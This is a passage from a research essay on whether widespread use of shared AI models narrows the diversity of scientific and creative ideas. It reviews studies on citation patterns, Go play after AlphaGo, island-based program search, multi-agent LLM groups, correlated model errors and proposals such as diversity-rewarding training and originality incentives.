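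The study also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many people build on one famous result without reading one another. This can lead several teams to do nearly the same work, and it hinders recombination, which requires people to notice what others have done. However, the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a non-AI paper, so using AI didn't confine later researchers to a narrow area. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the patterns they found.

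### Papers since ChatGPT

Evidence about LLMs in particular has to come from papers published since late 2022. Liu's newspaper article describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science, a large research database. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers each published more papers, and the papers became more similar in both content and style. A before-and-after comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes, because other things changed at the same time. For example, the pandemic had recently drawn researchers in many fields to the same subject.

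*More of the same?* (2026) suggests that scientific papers were growing more alike before scientists started writing with LLMs. In samples from two databases, a growing share of papers contained passages close in meaning to passages in recent work. The comparison always used the same number of earlier papers, so the increase didn't come from there being more papers to resemble. The largest rise came as scientists started using LLMs to write, and the study concludes that LLMs didn't start the trend but are plausibly its latest cause. Scientists who write to please the same journals and compete for the same grants might have become more alike without any AI.

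The timing looks less convincing over a longer history of one conference. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, and counts the four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. From 2009 to 2020, these made up about 0.39% of the phrases in use. The share rose above its earlier range in 2021, three conferences before any author could have used LLM tools, and stayed there until 2025. In 2026, when authors had presumably used LLMs most, it fell back to 0.39%. Such measures are also easy to distort. In the 2020 papers, the most commonly shared phrases came from a copyright notice.

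Some studies give better evidence of causation by comparing papers written with AI and papers written without it. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) reports that papers from other countries moved towards American scientific English if they were written with generative AI, compared with similar papers written without it. The difference appeared only after ChatGPT came out and was small, at about 0.5% in engineering and 0.2% in the social sciences. This is reasonably good evidence that LLMs influence style, but it doesn't show that they influence what researchers study.

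*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compares each computer science abstract with the most similar one by someone else. By September 2024, LLMs had altered an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the abstracts that were closest to another paper, and 18.7% in the rest. LLMs may have made those abstracts more alike, or people in crowded fields, where papers are already similar, may have used LLMs more. But papers with high and low LLM use were about equally close to work published in 2022, so they seem to have come from equally crowded fields. This favours the view that LLMs increased the similarity, though the study calls the evidence only suggestive. The evidence also covers only abstracts, which authors may ask an LLM to polish after finishing the research.

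*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ideas. It isn't entirely independent of the study of 41 million papers, because James Evans worked on both. In the newer study, 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that LLMs had developed from the scientists' own recent papers. Models that answered immediately produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, produced a wider range. This suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

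But no model proposed a null hypothesis without being asked, while scientists did so more freely. A null hypothesis holds that an expected effect doesn't exist, for instance that a popular soil treatment has no influence on the fungus. An analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 found that claims of no effect fell sharply and the range of ideas narrowed after ChatGPT's release. If LLMs contributed to this, they may have weakened one of the ways science corrects itself. Zollman's researchers gave up a good treatment after two unlucky results, and a community can also keep a useless one if nobody suggests that it doesn't work. The analysis again relies on timing, however, and journals had long preferred positive results.

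Scientists may narrow the range of ideas further when they choose among a model's suggestions. Those in Evans's study preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A model could therefore offer ten varied proposals and still add little variety to research if everyone picks the safest one.

### Whether narrower research means fewer discoveries

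None of these studies of published papers counts discoveries. A field that studies fewer topics may learn more about each of them, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can make results more reliable and produce practical solutions faster. They worry that scientists will all pursue the same approach in the same way and never look for a better one. Whether this matters depends on how often a field's better approaches can't be reached by gradually improving the current one, which the number of topics doesn't measure. The effect is also hard to judge this early, since a neglected approach may take decades to prove its worth and LLMs have been in wide use for about four years.

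Measures of novelty are more encouraging. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research that adopts AI contains more new combinations of existing knowledge than other research, and that other scientists cite it more in both the short and long term. This result is compatible with the finding about narrower topics, because each AI paper could combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group stay close to the same few subjects. But it is evidence against the assumption that narrower topics mean less inventive research. The result provides little evidence about chatbots, because publication records rarely show whether an author used one to find an idea or write a paragraph.

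There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that less variety must lead to fewer combinations. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that people need to understand ideas from other fields before they can combine them, and that AI makes this easier by putting specialist knowledge into standard terms. For instance, if AI tools describe a promising Alzheimer's compound and a cancer drug in the same way, a team working on Alzheimer's might notice that the two share a feature. Ghafouri predicts that AI will reduce variety at first and then produce a wave of new combinations, provided people treat its answers as raw material rather than simply accepting them.

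This is a prediction, and whether it holds depends on how far variety falls before the recovery. Suppose breeders and ecologists have ten ideas each, which makes 100 possible pairs, but they understand each other well enough to use only 10 of them. If a shared LLM reduces each group to seven ideas but lets them use half of the 49 pairs, they can try about 24 combinations, more than twice as many as before. If it reduces each group to three ideas, there are only nine pairs, so they have fewer combinations to try than before even if they understand all of them.

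## The case that innovation could continue with a shared AI source

A community can lose some of its variety and still innovate faster if AI helps it in other ways. AI could give everyone more ideas to combine, find options people have missed, or make ideas easier to test. A single AI system could also run many agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, and assign each a different line of research. If breeders and ecologists both gave up on a soil treatment, the system could keep a few agents working on it.

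### Knowing what to combine

Most possible combinations of ideas are useless, so inventors need some sense of which are worth trying. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) tested how much this sense matters in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*. They gave 1,243 people a game, adapted from one by Derex and Boyd, in which players combine items to make new ones. Some players saw pictures of real things, such as stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. The players who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could watch other people succeed.

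Yaman and colleagues simulated populations whose members copied successful combinations. These populations made about twice as many different things when their members could also generalise, for instance by trying blue paint on a log because red paint had worked.

An LLM could give people this kind of background knowledge in fields they never studied. A breeder who knows little about soil could find out which microbes are likely to affect her wheat. Shared knowledge doesn't have to prevent discovery. The players who saw real objects all knew much the same things about stones and branches, and this helped them because the game rewarded combinations that make sense in the real world. But shared knowledge does harm when it is wrong. Doctors who believed that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach had no reason to try antibiotics on ulcers.

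### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had a shared AI source for longer than scientists have. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. A similar free program came out in early 2017, and serious players now study with such programs.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program rated best. A move that lowered the chance by three percentage points scored 97. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in the records.

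The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. The estimates, which allow for differences between players and stages of the game, imply these average scores relative to a familiar move before superhuman AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 points |
| New move | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

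New moves used to be 0.6 points worse than familiar ones and are now only about 0.1 points worse, so players lose much less by experimenting.

Memorising the programs' moves can explain at most part of the change. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the older records, so that moves AI had played first would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

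There is some evidence that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. An AI used to judge moves may still favour AI-like ones, but these programs beat every human player, so their evaluations are probably better than ours.

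Players may also have learned a more general skill. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. The researchers added a stone at a random point and recorded how KataGo's forecast changed for each group of stones and each disputed area. They treated two parts as linked if their forecasts tended to change together. Professionals now keep more of these linked fights open at once. The rise was steepest after AlphaGo, but it began around 2008, when programs were far weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause.

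A new move in every game doesn't guarantee variety across the community, because players could all be making small changes to the same few openings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures community-wide variety in the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, using the diversity formula that Wright and colleagues applied to LLMs' claims. Players have tried 256 pairs of opening moves, but eight pairs account for 90% of the games.

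The variety of Go openings fell as players gathered from many small communities into a few large ones. It was high in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and reached its lowest point in 2012. AlphaGo came later, so it can't have caused the long decline. After AlphaGo arrived, variety rose moderately and the mix of openings changed unusually fast. The rate of change peaked in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared.

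Go's most inventive period is somewhat at odds with the case for separation, because a small, connected community produced great variety when its members wanted to experiment. In the early 1930s, young professionals in Japan tried radically new openings, most of which later disappeared. Japanese players were becoming better connected at the time. They had founded a national institute in 1924, and newspapers printed the games from major tournaments. The most varied period in the records had only 197 players.

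The evidence from chess is less encouraging. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the range of openings on an online platform narrowed as players gained experience with AI analysis. Some narrowing is harmless, because players lose nothing by dropping an opening they know is bad. We can't tell from the go records how many of the abandoned openings were bad and how many had just gone out of fashion.

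### A teacher from outside

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started with the rules and learned by playing against itself, adjusting according to who won. The original AlphaGo had studied human games but could still go beyond them. In its second game against Lee, it played its famous move 37, even though it estimated that a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as an example of knowledge that machines have and people lack, and looks for more such knowledge to teach people.

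An LLM learns first from human writing, so it may recommend breeding over soil treatment simply because breeders have published more. AlphaGo Zero's successors did not learn openings from people, so when they favour an opening that people also favour, the agreement is much better evidence that the opening is good. They did rediscover the main human openings. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a similar program and found that its choices matched the players' more often in later games. The match rose steeply once people could study with such programs, but it had been growing long before, which suggests that human players had been making real progress.

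Go is therefore an unusually favourable case. The shared source was mostly right, and it brought in ideas from outside the human tradition, much as a foreign school of players would if it had developed its own style in isolation and then made contact. Advocates of partial connectivity would expect such contact to produce a burst of change followed by renewed agreement. The Go case gives less reason to expect a lasting supply of new ideas from a source that everyone already uses.

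The difference between the two kinds of AI is smaller in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, because developers also train LLMs by trial and error on problems in those fields. A model can learn from this training that a popular method fails, but not that a popular idea of what makes research good is mistaken.

### Islands inside one program

A single AI system can contain something like separate communities. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built such a system, called FunSearch. An LLM writes short computer programs that try to solve a mathematical problem, and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch keeps the programs on separate "islands". To produce a new program, it picks an island, shows the LLM two of the better programs there, asks for another version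 and stores the result on the same island. Every four hours it deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

This is close to cultural group selection, except that nobody suffers when an island fails. The islands all used the same LLM and differed only because their programs had different histories. A shared source can therefore support different lines of work if each community gives it different material. Breeders and ecologists might get different suggestions if each group supplied its own trial results and didn't simply ask what to do next.

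FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found one with 512 points, larger than any that people had found. Only four of 140 runs succeeded, so making many separate attempts was important.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system that also keeps a population of programs, which an LLM changes and an evaluator scores. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers say islands partly inspired how it stores programs but give few details. The other inspiration is MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type, so a short program can survive even if a long one scores higher.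 In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an LLM agent runs each island and periodically receives the best programs from neighbouring islands.

Engineers have removed these arrangements to test whether they help. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that creates new variables from a dataset. Merging its islands into one population hurt its results more than any other change, because the search settled on a few dominant methods. The islands did best when they exchanged programs only after their own search had stalled. Exchanging them on a fixed schedule was worse, and taking programs from a random island was worse still. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system could beat AlphaEvolve's results only with a version of MAP-Elites.

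Other researchers doubt that AI needs islands. *The Little Scientist* (2026) argues that an agent which forms hypotheses and studies its failures can explore different possibilities deliberately. Stronger evidence comes from *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which compared 30 search designs on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million attempts. No design was reliably better on all the problems than the simplest one, which always tried to improve the best program so far. The full designs with islands ranked lowest.

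This result doesn't isolate the effect of islands, because the full designs also changed what the LLM saw and how many times it built on earlier work. The simple design had some separation too, since the researchers ran it five times independently and kept the best result. Their follow-up test is more informative about variety. It compared several ways to spend the computing needed for five full runs:

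| How the computing was used | Average score |
|---|---|
| One design chosen at random, run five times | 82.49% |
| The simple design, run five times | 84.35% |
| Five designs chosen at random, run once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve runs started, then cut to five, two and one | 85.75% |

The last method, the best schedule they tried, is a small-scale example of transient diversity. It starts with many approaches, gives each some time and then concentrates on the most successful. The gain is small, and it depends on early scores predicting final ones. Scores halfway through a run were a good guide, but scores a tenth of the way through were often a poor one. A scientific field that cut its weakest approaches too early could lose the one that would eventually have won.

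### Groups of LLM agents

Researchers have also repeated the human network experiments with LLMs in place of people. In an early example, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), six agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine them to make new things. In some groups all six agents saw one another's results, while in others they worked in three pairs with occasional visits between pairs, much as in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

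The partly connected groups made more things, but only when the experimenters built in perfect copying, so that whatever one agent made immediately appeared in its neighbours' collections. When the agents chose whether to copy, the two kinds of group did equally well. This fits the evidence from humans that separation helps most when people readily copy one another. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which explored no better on its own than an agent making random combinations, so it is weak evidence about current models.

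*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested 16 copies of one open model on Mason and Watts's map-searching task, using each of the eight networks from the original experiment. Every agent had three neighbours, but information reached the whole group faster in some networks than in others. With the standard instructions, the faster networks had no significant advantage. The agents tended to begin at the centre of the map, so they had little to tell one another.

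He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first position at random. The faster networks now did better, as they had with people. Adding the sentence raised the average reward by more than three times the difference between the networks, so for these agents, starting in different places mattered more than how they were connected. This is encouraging because the remedy was so simple, but somebody had to notice the problem before they could fix it.

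Such a simple remedy may not work for open-ended research. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Denser communication made the groups converge sooner. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven only raised the number of distinct ideas in the proposals from the equivalent of about 3.1 to about 3.3.

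Specialisation also failed to make the agents' proposals more varied. When Chen and colleagues told agents to act as experts from different fields, their proposals had a diversity score of 4.65, the lowest of any arrangement, compared with 8.08 for agents playing a group of junior researchers. The experts' proposals did score slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. A human ecologist has years of training that a breeder lacks, whereas the agents differed mainly in their instructions. Division of labour may therefore protect variety among people but not among copies of one model.

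*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reviews this research and finds the familiar pattern that more agents and more diversity help a group up to a point, then make it harder to coordinate. Together, the experiments favour partial connectivity, in which groups work apart for some time and exchange results later. One model can serve every group under this arrangement, provided the groups have different starting points.

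However, FunSearch scores all its islands by the same measure. Breeders and ecologists, who disagree about what counts as a good result, would need different evaluators. A system with one evaluator can preserve many ways of reaching a goal, but not disagreement about the goal itself. Its designers can also choose to merge the islands, whereas rival states in Europe could refuse to merge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

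In autumn 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science depended on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable can satisfy a list of conditions, each with up to three variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

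OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

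This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what most people believe. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, and the models still found that it was false. The episode also shows that people can build on such a discovery quickly.

The fact that two companies succeeded at nearly the same time is harder to interpret. Similar models may be so capable that several can solve the same hard problem, or they may tend toward the same problems and miss others, or both. The companies are also rivals with separate staff and models, so this is not an example of a world with a single AI source.

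Teams of agents have also produced long formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

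These two projects mainly confirmed results that mathematicians already accepted, so they are better evidence of AI's ability to divide and check work than of its originality. But they suggest that a shared AI source could remove mistakes from a community's common knowledge as well as spread them.

In all these cases, people had already agreed on the question and on what would count as an answer. A correct proof is correct even if everyone dislikes it, but we have no equivalent check for whether a wheat trial should measure harvests or soil, or whether a funding system rewards the right work. A whole community may need to use a new norm for decades before anyone can judge it. We also can't tell from these proofs whether AI would think of an important question that nobody had asked, since mathematicians had been interested in these problems for years.

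### When tests are the scarce resource

Losing some ideas would matter less if scientists already had more than they could test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the delays move to later stages, such as testing and checking.

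These are scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog doesn't prove that the ideas in it are good or different from one another. But it does suggest that many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. If so, AI will speed up innovation most where it also makes testing easier.

Quick tests can make people less reliant on expert opinion, as the game of Go shows. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a particular eighth move, and professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable record. Today a player could have a program evaluate the move in seconds. FunSearch also depends on an evaluator that can score programs quickly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it works best when the score shows how much better one attempt is than another, rather than only whether each one succeeded.

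A wheat trial still takes a season, even if an LLM suggests what to test. Suppose ten laboratories can each run ten trials a year. If they choose separately and never overlap, they test 100 treatments. If they all take the top ten from the same AI-generated list, they test only ten treatments, ten times each. The repetition makes the results more reliable, but leaves 90 treatments untested. Giving each laboratory a thousand more ideas would not help if they all ranked them the same way.

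When laboratories can test only a few of their ideas, the number of ideas matters less than it otherwise would, and it becomes more important that laboratories test different ones. The narrowing of scientific topics would therefore do the most harm in fields where experiments are slow and expensive.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to relying on similar models is that they may all miss the same thing. Suppose five models check a research plan, and each misses 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about one flaw in 3,000, since $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. If half of each model's misses are flaws that none of the five can detect, all five will miss at least one flaw in ten. Adding more models of the same kind would barely reduce that figure.

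The available evidence suggests that models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

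Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges score similar models higher. A second model may therefore approve an error because it would have made the same one.

These results have some innocent explanations. Some wrong answers are tempting to people as well, and if the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so a community may be safer with an accurate model whose errors are widely shared than with several poor ones whose errors differ, though the remaining errors will be harder to find. Shared choices can also cause problems when no answer is wrong. In the work by He and colleagues, starting at the centre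 of the map is a sensible choice for one agent and only becomes a problem when all sixteen make it.

The best protection against errors that models share is a check that doesn't depend on an LLM's judgement. The software that checks a formal proof follows fixed rules, so it will reject a false step even if every model labels it correct. A field trial can test a new wheat treatment in much the same way, though more slowly and with more noise. But to decide what makes a good field trial, breeders can only ask other scientists, who may have learned the answer from the same models.

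## Proposals for keeping ideas diverse, and their costs

A wheat breeder who gets better trial plans from an LLM has a good reason to keep using it, even if she worries that her whole field is starting to plan trials the same way. She gets all of the benefit of her better plans, but everyone in the field shares the loss of different approaches. If she alone stopped using the LLM, she would fall behind her colleagues, and the field's trial plans would be hardly more diverse.

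Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, measured both sides of this trade. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, with a short explanation of each. Some wrote without AI. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third group invented their own metaphors and then saw five AI-written explanations. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the others on the same subject, so higher numbers mean less variety:

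| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI explains the writer's own metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Raters who didn't know how the metaphors had been written preferred those written with AI suggestions. Native speakers gained nearly five points out of 100 for novelty and surprise, and both groups gained three or four for aptness and clarity. So the way of working that helped writers most also reduced the variety of their metaphors as a whole the most. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors, so they do little to make up for the lost variety if innovation depends on the best ideas.

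*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how sensible choices can leave everybody worse off. In their model, people work in pairs and split the value of what they produce. In one example, a person's own work takes 2 units of effort and is worth 4.5, so if everyone works without AI, each person gets 2.5 after subtracting effort. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, and the first person to switch gets 3. But AI's output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on it. People keep switching until half use AI, when its output is worth 3.5. Everyone then gets 2.25 because their partners contribute less, yet nobody would gain by switching back.

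The assumption about quality looks wrong so far, because models have improved a lot as their use has spread. The argument may still apply to variety, because each user bears only a small part of the loss she causes. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) similarly treats ideas as a shared resource that loses value when it is crowded. It proposes that developers sample a model repeatedly before release and check whether its ideas are more crowded than those of unaided people. Such a test could identify the models that narrow ideas most, but it wouldn't give users a reason to avoid them.

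### Changing the models

USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a proposal by Yalda Daryani and colleagues to train models on more text from different languages and regions, and to consult anthropologists, linguists and members of the communities concerned. They also want the people who rate a model's answers to use several cultural standards. They say companies already hire raters in many countries but train them to apply Western criteria.

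This proposal has not been tested. It could make a model better informed about minority approaches, such as soil treatment in the wheat example. But if the model then gave every scientist the same balanced recommendation, the two schools would still converge, though on a position that represented both more fairly.

Developers could also reward a model for giving different answers to the same question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. The model answers a prompt several times, and a second model judges which answers mean the same thing. Each answer then earns

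$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} \times \text{share of the other answers that differ from it}$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes each differ from all three others, so they keep their full scores. A pun with a quality of 0.9 would score 0.6, less than an unusual joke with a quality of 0.8.

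Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training that rewards only quality, using two sizes of the Llama model:

| | Quality (win rate) | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Small model, quality rewarded | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Small model, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Large model, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Large model, quality rewarded | 73.3% | 2.31 |
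| Large model, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Before training with DARLING, the large model recommended Amazon in all four of its answers when asked where to buy a leather wallet. Afterwards, it named three different shops in four answers. Another AI model judged the quality, so human readers might see a smaller improvement. But DARLING also raised accuracy on competition mathematics, which gives developers a reason to adopt it even if they don't care about diversity.

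Varied answers would help the ten teams in the earlier example, because the teams would be much less likely to all neglect soil treatment. However, the variety would be spread at random across breeders and ecologists. A team that got the answer "soil" in March might get "breeding" in June, whereas a research programme needs people who keep working on an idea for years.

Other technical methods have the same limit. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gets more varied answers by restoring parts of a model to their state before post-training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to link different kinds of answer to explicit labels. A cruder method is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. Rios-Sialer (2026) warns in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that this adds more incoherence than novelty. When Dong and Yakura raised the temperature to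 the maximum for one older model, about one word in seven was gibberish.

Users can ask for several answers at once without waiting for better training. Verbalized sampling asks the model for a set of answers with a probability for each. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it works no better than just asking for many answers. Carichon and colleagues likewise found that short instructions to be "wild" or to avoid the usual categories often worked better than elaborate creativity methods. But a longer list doesn't make research more diverse if every laboratory receives the same ten ideas and tests the first.

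Separately built models seem more likely to produce lasting differences. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write stories and scientific hypotheses with AI. When asked why the stars might be disappearing from the sky, one model kept proposing dark matter, while people working alone suggested aliens, a huge cloud, and an artist erasing an illusion. Replacing that model with a mixture of five models, which also played a range of characters, made the results more varied in most settings.

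This doesn't show what separate national models would do. Four of the five models came from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI, and the study didn't distinguish the models' effect from that of the characters. Peter and colleagues had already found that post-training narrowed the answers of American, French and Chinese models alike. A national or specialist model would probably need different texts and different raters to be worth having. A model trained on ecologists' field notes and rated by ecologists could help preserve their standards as well as their ideas, but it might also preserve their mistakes.

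Having AI models play different characters is a weak substitute for real communities. Dong and Yakura gave models the age, education, first language and other details of each human writer, and had them write metaphors as that person. Even the most varied set had only about three quarters of the diversity of the metaphors that people wrote without AI. Newer models may do better.

### Changing how people use them

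The simplest advice to users is to come up with their own ideas before asking a model. In *Timing Matters* (2025), an experiment with 60 people, those who used an LLM only after listing their own ideas ended up with ideas less like the model's, but their ideas weren't significantly more varied.

Dong and Yakura's results are more encouraging, since people who invented their own metaphors kept nearly all of their variety. Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because texts were more varied when AI suggested the ideas and people did the writing than when the roles were reversed.

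Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole texts, so a shared AI style counted as similarity. Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors alone. When they included the explanations, people who had used AI only for explanations no longer had a clear advantage over people who had taken metaphors from it. AI can therefore make writing more uniform without making its ideas more uniform. The ideas matter more for innovation, although a one-line metaphor is very different from a research programme.

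People may be influenced by an AI's suggestions even when they reject them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics an AI had suggested were more likely to appear in people's essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted from it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that complete answers made people's writing more similar to the AI's than outlines did.

AI could instead ask questions and leave the ideas to the user. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and then improve their ideas in different ways:

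| | Quality | Variety | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |

Answering questions improved people's ideas without making them less varied, but the ideas of people who used an ordinary chatbot were just as varied. In a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, the chatbot users had more varied ideas than those who answered questions. The more dependable finding is that letting AI rewrite an idea in one step produces good but similar results. This was also the least tiring option, and in a sample of conversations, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without developing it further. Many people who have a choice will therefore choose this method, even though it reduces variety the most.

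AI can also criticise a group's ideas. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an LLM played devil's advocate in group discussions. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, but participants described its effect on decisions as subtle. A breeder could use an LLM this way to get a good statement of the ecologists' case. Somebody would still have to run the soil trial, and an LLM that shares the breeders' blind spots may never suggest it.

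### Changing what institutions reward

Good habits are hard to keep up if they put people at a disadvantage, so institutions may have to change the rewards. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) paid some participants for being original relative to the others, and some for technical quality. In an experiment with 400 people writing advertisements for a camera, AI users paid for originality produced more varied work than those paid for quality on six of seven measures. They still used the AI but copied less from it. Typically, about 67% of their text could be traced to the AI, compared with 87% for those paid for quality. A smaller experiment with short stories found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

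The originality bonus slightly lowered quality and did not fully restore the variety of ideas found among people working without AI. It also rewarded individuals for standing out, which is different from sustaining a community. A scientist can earn such a bonus by giving a study an unusual title while running the same trial as everyone else.

Funding rival programmes reaches further, because it pays for the laboratories, students and careers that keep an approach alive. The evidence for it comes mainly from models and history, and the benefit depends on how much each programme suffers from having less money. Suppose breeding has a 60% chance of defeating the fungus if it gets the whole budget. With half the budget each, the two programmes' chances might be as follows, assuming that they succeed or fail independently:

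| Breeding | Soil treatment | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 52% |

In the last case, the funder would have done better to back breeding alone. Even in the first case, the two teams may spend years solving the same problems, and if breeding works, the money for soil treatment may look wasted.

Delaying exchange between teams takes fewer resources. The Event Horizon Telescope project barred its four imaging teams from discussing results or even warning each other about poor data, according to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019). The teams had practised on artificial data, and happened to divide evenly between two main methods. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) explains that either method can reflect the user's biases, so it mattered that all four teams found a ring.

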